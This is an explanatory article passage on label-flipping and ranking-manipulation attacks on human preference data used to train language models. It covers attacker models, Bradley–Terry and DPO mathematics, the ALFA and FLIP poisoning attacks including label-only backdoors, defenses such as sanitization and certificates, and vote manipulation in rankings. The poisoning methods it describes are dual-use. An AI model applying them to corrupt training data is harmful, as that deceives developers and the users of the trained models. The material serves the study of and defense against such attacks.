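# Label-flipping and ranking manipulation attacks on human preference data

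## Pairwise preferences, the models trained on them, and what a flipped label is

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A label-flipping attack reverses some of those marks without changing the text. It is a kind of data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. Researchers have studied flipped labels in ordinary classifiers since at least 2012, but most of the work on flipped preferences dates from 2024 or later.

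Human preference data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer the annotator preferred. Training a model on such pairs is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Where the labels come from

Much later practice follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI, and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. This makes attacks harder to count, because one dishonest ranking of nine answers can flip anything from a single label (if two neighbors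 are swapped) to all 36 (if the whole order is reversed). The comparisons covered about 33,000 training prompts. If the contractors had shared them evenly, each would have decided the labels on about 825 prompts, or 2.5 percent of the data.

Other interfaces produce the same kind of record. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which annotators talked with a model and then marked their preference between two answers on a graded scale. Training used only the side of the scale they picked, so weak and strong preferences for the same answer became the same label. Consumer products also collect comparisons. For example, the image generator Midjourney trains on which picture its users select.

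There is no public figure for how much of this work people still do. A label from a frontier model costs less than a cent, while a human label costs a dollar or more. Lambert, whose book has a November 2026 edition, advises newcomers to start with AI feedback. He also reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that some pipelines send the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of the workers the company engages through data work platforms. Human labels have probably become a smaller share of preference data, but they are still used to train current models.

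According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms. This gives a rough size for the group from which a dishonest annotator could come, though some of these people did adversarial testing rather than comparisons. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. The failures Anthropic disclosed were missing safety filters and a few contractors who obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. Neither involved altered labels.

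Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, list several ways an attacker can tamper with preference data. An attacker can sign up as an annotator on a crowdwork site or through an outsourcing firm, pay existing annotators, open fake user accounts, or spread malware that submits comparisons in a user's name. A labeling vendor, which collects the judgments and delivers them in batches, could also rewrite labels before the developer sees them. Each method has limits, such as the number of accounts an attacker can open or the money available for bribes. The largest number of labels the attacker can flip within these limits is the attack budget.

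Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that the most realistic attacker on preference data is arguably a malicious annotator who can change only the label. That seems right when the developer supplies both the prompt and the answers. It is less clear for interfaces like Anthropic's early one, where the annotator also writes one side of the conversation and so could insert malicious text too.

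### How a label turns into model behavior

Training methods need an assumption about how preferences produce labels, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Every item $i$ has a score $u_i$, and the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

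$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}=\sigma(u_i-u_j),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Rearranging the formula gives $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=u_i-u_j$, so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds.

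Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The model also gives each item only one score, so when annotators have opposed tastes, the fitted scores are a compromise between them.

In RLHF the items are answers, and a neural network called a reward model computes the scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the loss

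$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer labeled as preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). $D$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$. The loss falls as the scores of labeled winners rise relative to those of labeled losers.

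The developer then optimizes the language model against these scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

In this objective, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, called the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it generates $y$ in response to $x$. The prompts now come from $D$, but the policy generates the answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers the policy generates, and it is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta>0$ sets how strongly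 the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward unusual answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

Developers cannot directly differentiate this objective because generating text means choosing discrete words. They usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy in limited steps. The reward-model pipeline consists of training a reward model and then running PPO against it. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in their PPO stage had no human labels, so a flipped label in such a pipeline can affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

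Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same objective. Fix a prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$, and define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. For any policy $\pi$, the penalized objective at this prompt then equals

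$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The $Z(x)$ term does not depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi_r$. Taking logarithms in its definition and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains no reward function at all. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, and write $h_\theta$ for the part of an answer's reward that survives the cancellation:

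$$h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Fitting the policy to the labels, as one would fit a reward model, yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. The formula is the reward-model loss with $h_\theta$ in place of the reward, and training makes the labeled winner more likely relative to the loser. In the ideal case, the reward-model pipeline and DPO arrive at the same policy. With finite data and real networks, they can produce different policies, so flips may affect them differently.

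### The flip itself

Kusaka and colleagues write each labeled record as $(x_i,y_i,z_i,w_i)$, where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ and $z_i$ are the two answers, and $w_i$ is $+1$ if the annotator preferred $y_i$ and $-1$ if the annotator preferred $z_i$. A label flip replaces $w_i$ with $-w_i$ and changes nothing else. In the losses above, this swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$. A label-only attack makes only such flips, and its poison rate is the fraction of training pairs that it flips.

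Flipping a label adds exactly $m$ to the pair's loss, where $m$ is the margin by which the model currently scores the original winner above the loser. The pair contributes $-\log\sigma(m)$ before the flip and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ afterwards.

Now suppose that 100 annotators compare answers A and B to one prompt, and 70 prefer A. The loss for a score gap $g$ is $-70\log\sigma(g)-30\log\sigma(-g)$, which is smallest where $\sigma(g)=0.7$. The fitted gap is therefore $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85. An attacker starts turning votes for A into votes for B:

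| Flips | Votes for A | Votes for B | Fitted score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 21 | 49 | 51 | −0.04 |
| 40 | 30 | 70 | −0.85 |

Each flip moves one vote from A to B, which cuts A's lead of 40 by two. Twenty flips produce a tie, and twenty-one reverse the preference.

The policy can change far more than the scores do. Under the formula for $\pi_r$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by $e^{g/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy writes A and B equally often. With the original labels, A ends up about 4,800 times as likely as B. After twenty-one flips, it is about two thirds as likely. Changes this large are unlikely in practice, because real training stops well short of this optimum and each prompt shares the network's parameters with thousands of others.

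Those ties between prompts also limit how well the voting picture describes an attack on a real dataset. If a pair has only one label, a single flip reverses the recorded preference, but what the model learns about the two answers still depends on similar pairs elsewhere in the data. The poison rate also depends on the size of the dataset. Twenty-one flips among 100,000 pairs are a poison rate of 0.021 percent, even if they make up 21 percent of the labels on the question the attacker targets.

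### Telling flips from noise, added text and honest dissent

Preference data contains many doubtful labels even without an attacker. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates this random noise, which comes from annotators' mistakes and limited expertise, from flips that an attacker selects to steer the model. In the vote between A and B, reversing twenty labels at random would change, on average, 14 votes for A and 6 for B, leaving A ahead by 62 to 38 with a fitted gap of 0.49. If every label has the same chance of being reversed, and that chance is below one half, the errors never overturn the majority on average. An attacker who reverses twenty votes for A produces a tie.

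Content injection means adding or editing prompts or answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which deals with training on datasets collected in advance, contrasts flipping existing labels with appending poisoned examples. An attacker who appended new comparisons of A and B, all won by B, would need 40 to reach a tie and 41 to reverse the preference, twice the number of flips. But an injector can also write any pair the attack needs, while a flipper can only use pairs already in the dataset and will fail if none of them bears on the attacker's aim. A triggered attack, or backdoor, is a separate category, defined by an effect that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen word or pattern.

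Honest minority opinion is much harder to distinguish from an attack. One annotator might sincerely prefer long answers, while another is paid by someone who wants a wordy model to mark the longer answer every time. If both judge the same pairs and submit the same labels, any training procedure that sees only the finished dataset will treat them identically.

Whether either annotator flipped any labels depends on which labels theirs are compared with. Kusaka and colleagues count flips from the benign labels, which most naturally means the labels the annotator would have given without an attack. By that standard, the sincere annotator flipped none, and the paid annotator flipped only the pairs on which they would otherwise have chosen the shorter answer. If the paid annotator would have chosen the longer answer on 60 of 100 pairs anyway, they flipped 40 labels, and if they would have chosen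 it on all 100, they flipped none.

Other starting points are possible, though they work less well. One could compare each label with the majority's choice, but then every dissenter counts as an attacker, which is plainly wrong for data where more than a quarter of judgments conflict. One could compare it with the written guidelines. If these tell annotators to ignore length, both annotators have mislabeled pairs, and the sincere one's errors belong with random label noise even though they all lean the same way. ("Random" is a loose word here. It covers any wrong or disputed label that nobody chose in order to steer the model.)

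Whether a label was flipped depends on how it was produced, which cannot be determined from the label alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably find poisoned labels, since a strange label may be someone's sincere preference. A developer can look at account and payment records or ask other people to judge the same pairs, though if they disagree with an annotator, that shows only that the annotator is unusual. Pairs with a checkable answer, such as a solution to a math problem, are easier because anyone can redo the check.

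Because of the same ambiguity, a filtering method that discounts the paid annotator's labels discounts the sincere one's by just as much. Many developers would accept that for a preference about length, since Lambert describes verbosity as a known bias that is comparatively easy to detect and correct in training. They might not accept it for a preference about politics or religion, and Lambert treats whether disagreement among annotators is noise or signal as an open question in the field.

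### What attackers know and what they are after

An attacker needs information to choose flips well, and Wu and colleagues treat knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of the data. In the white-box model setting, the attacker knows the architecture that the developer will train. In the black-box model setting, the attacker does not. They assume no attacker knows the random starting values of training. An attacker with white-box access to the data knows the whole dataset, while one with black-box access knows only part of it and can flip labels only in that part.

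These settings roughly correspond to different people. A contractor sees the pairs they label and probably doesn't know what model will be trained on them. An employee of the labeling vendor may see a whole delivery. Someone who tampers with a public dataset that a developer uses to train an open model could know nearly everything. Kusaka and colleagues give their attacker access to the full labeled dataset and say they are interested in the worst case for the developer, so their results don't predict what one dishonest contractor could do.

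Attackers also differ in what they want. Most of the literature on classifiers assumes that the attacker wants to cause as many wrong predictions as possible, but attacks on preference data more often have a chosen target. Wu and colleagues study attempts to raise or lower the scores of particular outcomes. For example, a firm might want a recommender to rate a rival's product lower, or someone might want a chatbot to stop offering vaccine information when users ask about an infectious disease. Kusaka and colleagues consider a broader goal, a target policy that describes how the trained model should behave across all prompts. This target must be the best policy for some reward function that the developer's reward model can represent.

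Developers tend to notice general damage to a reward model, because the model then predicts held-out comparisons badly. An attacker with a narrow target wants accuracy on those comparisons to look normal, so Wu and colleagues measure how well an attack stays hidden by the drop in overall test accuracy.

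## Label flipping against ordinary classifiers

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Researchers call wrong labels adversarial label noise when an attacker chose them to damage or steer the model. As in the vote between two answers, such labels do more harm than the same number of random errors.

### How much malicious error a learner can tolerate

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, Kearns and Li proved a limit that applies to any learner, however many examples it sees and however much computing power it has. The learner receives random examples of an unknown rule and must find a hypothesis that is wrong on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of positive examples and of negative ones. With probability $\eta$, an adversary who knows the rule and the learner's internal state substitutes an example of their own.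 For almost any family of candidate rules, the learner can succeed only if

$$\eta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

An error rate below 10 percent therefore requires a malicious rate below about 9.1 percent.

The proof uses two rules that disagree on two inputs, $u$ and $w$. Rule 1 labels $u$ positive and $w$ negative, and rule 2 does the reverse. Suppose rule 1 is true and a random positive example is $u$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Whenever the adversary can replace an example, it substitutes $w$, so the learner sees $u$ with probability $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and $w$ with probability $\eta$. If rule 2 is true, the adversary does the same with $u$ and $w$ swapped. The two probabilities are equal when $\eta=\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. At that rate the data look identical under both rules, and the learner can only guess. Kearns and Li contrast this with random classification noise,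 where every label has the same independent chance of being wrong. For some families of rules, efficient learners can tolerate any such chance below one half.

Their adversary can replace whole examples, which a label flipper cannot do, but a similar argument works for flips alone. Suppose two rules disagree on 20 percent of inputs. Whichever rule is true, the attacker flips half the labels in that region, or 10 percent of all labels, so the labels there fit both rules equally well. Any prediction there is wrong under one of the rules, so the learner errs on at least 10 percent of inputs under at least one of them. Random flips at the same rate would leave about 90 percent of the labels in that region matching the true rule.

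### The attack as a two-level problem

Much of the early work on attacks dealt with support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. A linear SVM has a flat boundary, while one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can have a curved one. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, searched for the label flips that most increased an SVM's error on separate validation data. They also proposed defending SVMs with a simple correction to the matrix of similarities between training examples.

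A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote the attacker's task as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{z}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}V\big(y,f_{S'}(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i z_i\le C,$$

$$f_{S'}\in\arg\min_f\;\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}V\big(y_i(1-2z_i),f(x_i)\big)+\|f\|^2.$$

Each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker flips it and 0 otherwise. In the first line, the attacker chooses flips to maximize the trained classifier's loss on a test set $T$. In the second line, the learner fits that classifier, $f_{S'}$, to the altered training set $S'$. $V$ measures the loss on each example, and $\gamma$ sets how much fit matters relative to simplicity. Flipping label $i$ adds $c_i$ to a total that can't exceed $C$. When every $c_i$ is 1, $C$ is the attack budget, the maximum number of labels the attacker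 can flip.

The best set of labels to flip is hard to find because each flip changes the classifier, and so changes how much damage every other flip does. To find it, an attacker would have to retrain the classifier for each combination. There are more than $7\times10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues stopped their exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation.

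Their heuristic, ALFA, looks instead for an altered dataset that the original classifier fits badly and the retrained one fits well. It works as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data. List each training example twice, once with each label, and record the loss $\xi_i$ of every entry under this SVM.
2. Give each entry a weight $q_i$ between 0 and 1. The two weights for an example must sum to 1, and the flipped entries' total cost must stay within the budget. Choose the weights that minimize $\sum_i q_i(\epsilon_i-\xi_i)$, where $\epsilon_i$ is the entry's loss under the attacked SVM (zero on the first pass).
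3. Retrain the SVM on the weighted entries and update each $\epsilon_i$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle, usually within 5 to 10 rounds, and then flip the labels with the largest weights.

The first pass favors examples that the original SVM classified most confidently, since flipping these produces the largest losses. Later passes give less weight to flips that the retrained SVM fails to fit. The whole procedure took about three seconds for 300 training examples.

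On synthetic data with 20 of 100 labels flipped, ALFA raised the error of an RBF SVM from 3.2 to 32.4 percent on one pattern and from 5.1 to 40.8 percent on another. Twenty random flips hardly changed the error. Xiao and colleagues then used ten public datasets and measured what percentage of labels they had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing. These are the results for four of them, with 200 training examples each:

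| Dataset | Linear, random flips | Linear, ALFA | RBF, random flips | RBF, ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 37.0 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| letter | 40.2 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 10.9 |
| dna | 42.5 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 17.0 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 22.3 |

ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets with the RBF kernel, but its advantage was much less clear with the linear kernel. There, flipping the examples farthest from the boundary worked better than ALFA on four datasets, and even random flips worked better on dna. Predicting how the learner will respond seems to help mainly when the model is flexible.

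These percentages come from tiny training sets. On covtype, 2.2 percent of 200 labels is about four flips, and the required share for the RBF kernel rose from 1.4 percent with 100 examples to 3.9 percent with 300. Applying them to a preference dataset with 100,000 pairs would be a mistake. The comparison with random noise is more useful, as is a further test in which Xiao and colleagues attacked the corrected SVM that Biggio and colleagues proposed. That SVM withstood random flips, but ALFA still degraded it badly.

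Newer attacks change what the attacker can see or exploit. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker chooses flips batch by batch during training. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) considers an attacker who picks flips to exploit the method developers use to select part of their data for training.

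### Backdoors made only of labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor in an image classifier by changing only the training labels. Normally, the attacker must also alter images, stamping a trigger such as a faint wave pattern on some training pictures and mislabeling them so that the model learns to associate the trigger with the wrong label. With FLIP, the trigger never appears in the training data, so a model trained on clean images can still be backdoored, contrary to what many people had assumed.

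FLIP starts by training "expert" models on conventionally backdoored images and saving their parameters along the way. It then searches for labels on the clean images that would move a model's parameters in nearly the same direction. At a saved point $\theta_k$, the expert's next step leads to $\theta_{k+1}$, while a step on clean images with the candidate labels leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The search adjusts the labels to minimize

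$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}.$$

The labels are soft at this stage, so each image can be partly "truck" and partly "deer". In the last step, the attacker ranks the images by how far the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the correct one, and flips the labels of those at the top. The backdoor comes from the combined effect of many labels, so no single flipped image has to resemble the trigger.

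Jha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Flipping 1,000 labels, or 2 percent, made the model classify 99.4 percent of trucks carrying the wave pattern as deer. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4 to 90.7 percent. The attack worked 54.9 percent of the time with 300 flips and only 12.4 percent with 150. When the trigger was three altered pixels instead of the wave pattern, even 1,500 flips worked only 29.9 percent of the time.

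The attacker did not need to know the victim's architecture. With 1,500 flips, labels designed for one network gave the attack a 98 percent success rate on a larger one, though the rate fell to 40 percent when the victim fine-tuned only the last layer of a large pretrained model. The fine-tuning case is the closest to preference training, which also starts from a pretrained model but usually updates many more parameters.

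### Relabeling and certificates

The simplest defense is to look for labels that differ from those of similar examples. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, reasoned that an effective attacker flips the labels of points far from the decision boundary, where a wrong label stands out from its neighbors. Their method finds each training point's $k$ nearest neighbors. If the share of neighbors with the most common label reaches a threshold, the method assigns that label to the point.

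The relabeling defense was tested against a greedy attack that tries every possible flip, retraining the classifier each time, then keeps the most damaging flip and repeats. Choosing 20 flips among 100 training points takes 1,810 retrainings, which is manageable for a linear classifier but infeasible for a large language model. The attack multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. Relabeling brought the error rate back almost to its original level. However, it slightly worsened the classifier when there was no attack, and choosing $k$ required a small validation set that the attacker could not alter.

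How well such a check works on a backdoor depends heavily on how it measures similarity. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced FLIP at 1,500 flips and applied one neighbor check to several sets of image features. For an attack designed to make a model classify dogs as cats, they measured the chance that the check ranked a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random honest one. This was 0.546, barely better than chance, when the features came from the poisoned model, because that model had already learned to fit the false labels. It rose to 0.967 with features from a public image model that had not been trained on those labels.

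Deleting suspicious images and retraining removed the backdoor completely for one pair of classes. For the other three pairs, it still worked about 24 percent of the time even with the best check, which compares each image with the average of its class. An attacker who knew about that check could choose flips so that it caught only 1.4 percent of them. But the resulting backdoor worked less than 30 percent of the time even without a defense, compared with 94.7 percent for the unrestricted attack.

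A certificate avoids this contest by guaranteeing that no set of $r$ flips, however clever, can change a given prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained one by adding noise on purpose. Imagine training a classifier many times, each time flipping every label with probability $q$, and taking a majority vote. If the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, no attacker can change the result with $r$ flips as long as

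$$r\le\frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

A 99 percent majority certifies robustness to 19 flips when $q=0.4$, but to none when $q=0.1$. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same majority but makes large majorities harder to reach.

The method uses a linear classifier on fixed features, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a formula can bound the vote share without repeating the training. On a dog-versus-fish task with 1,800 training images, 23 flips or fewer could change more than 99 percent of an undefended model's predictions. The smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3 percent of test images at 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell to 50 percent at 175 flips, or 0.35 percent of the labels.

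Current certification methods more often split the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each and have the classifiers vote, so one flip can affect only one vote. Older versions assumed that a single flip was always enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand. On CIFAR-10, this method with 10 parts certified up to 26.5 percent more flips for the median test image than the older approach with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealization, and real networks still need looser bounds.

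FLIP is still a strong attack against an undefended model, and the best defenses either work only partially or apply only to simplified models. None of these results involves a language model.

### What changes when the labels are preferences

In the simplest case, the mathematics carries over exactly. Suppose a reward model computes its score as $r(x,y)=v\cdot\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a fixed list of features and $v$ a list of learned weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that answer $y$ beats answer $z$ is

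$$\sigma\big(v\cdot[\psi(x,y)-\psi(x,z)]\big).$$

This is logistic regression, an ordinary two-class classifier, applied to the feature difference between the answers. Flipping a preference label is the same as flipping a class label, so the two-level problem, the rapid growth in possible combinations, and the gap between random and chosen flips all carry over. Smoothing could in principle certify which of two given answers a linear scorer scores higher. For a full reward model the match is only approximate, because its features also change during training.

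Neighbor checks transfer less well to preference data because a preference label is relative. The order of answers in a pair is arbitrary, so two pairs can record the same preference with opposite labels. A defender can fix this by adding a mirrored copy of each pair. The harder problem is that similar differences between answers may deserve different labels depending on the prompt. For example, extra length can improve one answer and make another worse.

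Preference comparisons also often have no ground truth. Someone can check whether a picture labeled "deer" shows a deer, and so can build the trusted validation set that Paudice and colleagues relied on. If all comparisons were equally contentious, the 72.6 percent agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors would mean that roughly one honest label in six disagreed with the majority. If an attacker then flipped another 3 percent of labels, always against the majority, a check that flagged every dissenting label would catch all the flips, but about five of every six labels it flagged would be honest.

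Attackers on preference data usually want a specific outcome rather than general error, so the SVM attacks are a poor guide to their aims. The closest precedents are FLIP and *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), which looks for the fewest label changes that give one chosen input the attacker's preferred class, such as loan approval. Gradient-based attacks on reward models keep the two-level structure of the SVM attacks but target the score of chosen answers instead of general error.

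Finally, a classifier's prediction is the end product, while a reward model's score may only be an input to further training. A small distortion in the scores could grow if the policy learns to exploit it during PPO, or shrink if the penalty for diverging from the reference policy keeps the model away from the affected answers. A certificate for the choice between two fixed answers does not cover either effect, or the shifts in answer probabilities that flips can cause under DPO without changing which answer is preferred.

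## Manipulating rankings computed from pairwise votes

Rank aggregation computes one ranking of many items, such as tennis players, products or language models, from many pairwise comparisons. Flipping the label on one pair can change the rank of an item outside that pair, which is easy to see with only a few items and no neural network.

### Three ways to compute a ranking

Suppose voters compare each pair of items A, B and C 100 times. A beats B 52–48, A beats C 70–30, and B beats C 72–28. In total, A has 122 wins, B has 120 and C has 58.

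Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood picks the scores that make these results most probable. At those scores, each item's actual number of wins $W_i$ equals the number its score predicts:

$$W_i=\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(u_i-u_j),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ and $j$ met. If all pairs meet equally often, a higher score always predicts more wins, so the ranking simply follows total wins. A comes first, with a score 0.028 above B's.

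Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, studied attacks on two other methods. HodgeRank works on a comparison graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins every pair that voters compared. For each line, let $m_{ij}$ be the share of votes for $i$ minus the share for $j$. HodgeRank finds the scores $s$ whose differences best match these margins by least squares:

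$$\min_s \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j-m_{ij})^2.$$

The margins in the example are 0.04 for A over B, 0.44 for B over C, and 0.40 for A over C. No scores can fit all three, because the first two add up to 0.48, not 0.40. HodgeRank spreads the mismatch across the three margins and gives A a score of 0.147, B 0.133 and C −0.280.

Rank Centrality uses a random walk. A walker standing at item $i$ moves to item $j$ with probability

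$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\cdot\frac{w_{ji}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}},$$

and otherwise stays put. Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of votes for $i$ over $j$, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of opponents any item has, which is 2 in the example. The walker tends to move from losers to winners, and an item's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. This comes to 42.3 percent for A, 40.7 percent for B and 17.0 percent for C.

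All three methods use indirect evidence. A's result against C is evidence about how A compares with B, because B also played C. Fang and colleagues note that this lets a ranking cover pairs that never met, if chains of comparisons connect all the items. Using indirect evidence also gives an attacker more votes to choose from. The table shows A's lead over B after several sets of flips.

| Labels flipped | Total wins (A, B, C) | Bradley–Terry | HodgeRank | Rank Centrality |
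|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122, 120, 58 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Two, from A to B | 120, 122, 58 | −0.028 | −0.013 | −0.009 |
| Three, from A to C | 119, 120, 61 | −0.014 | −0.007 | 0.003 |
| Four, from A to C | 118, 120, 62 | −0.028 | −0.013 | −0.002 |

Flipping two of A's wins over B puts B first under every method. Flipping three of A's wins over C does the same under Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank, even though no vote involving B changes and A still beats B 52–48 head to head. Each flip takes a win from A and gives it to C, which is too far behind to take first place. Rank Centrality needs a fourth flip because its scores also depend on which opponents an item beat. An attacker who can only add votes would have to add three wins for B over A to put B first under Bradley–Terry.

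B is this easy to promote because A leads by only two wins, which is small compared with chance variation. If someone collected another 300 votes from the same population, the difference between A's and B's total wins would typically change by about 12 (one standard deviation) by chance alone.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies

Three voters could cause the A–C flips by lying about their own preferences. Suppose each of them compares all three pairs and honestly ranks B first, A second and C last. If they all claim to prefer C to A, B wins.

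Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that opportunities for manipulation are almost unavoidable. Their theorem concerns rules that pick one winner from the voters' complete rankings, where voters may hold any ranking and at least three alternatives can win. Unless one voter always dictates the result, a voter can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by submitting a false ranking. When every voter compares every pair consistently, ranking items by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, which gives each item a point for every item a voter ranks below it. The theorem applies to this rule, so changing the formula that turns votes into scores will not remove the problem.

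The theorem doesn't establish how often these situations arise or how many votes a manipulation takes. In a large electorate, a single voter can rarely change the outcome. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a site where each visitor judges one random pair, since those visitors never submit a ranking.

The theorem also concerns voters who misreport their own preferences, whereas most label flipping changes other people's votes. With only two alternatives, no voter can gain by lying under majority rule, but someone who can rewrite other people's ballots can still overturn the result. A rule that makes honesty the best policy for each annotator therefore offers no protection against a labeling vendor who changes the labels afterwards. Strategyproof preference learning, which tries to give annotators no reason to lie, has to restrict the preferences or rules it considers so that the theorem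 doesn't apply.

### Rewriting a finished set of votes

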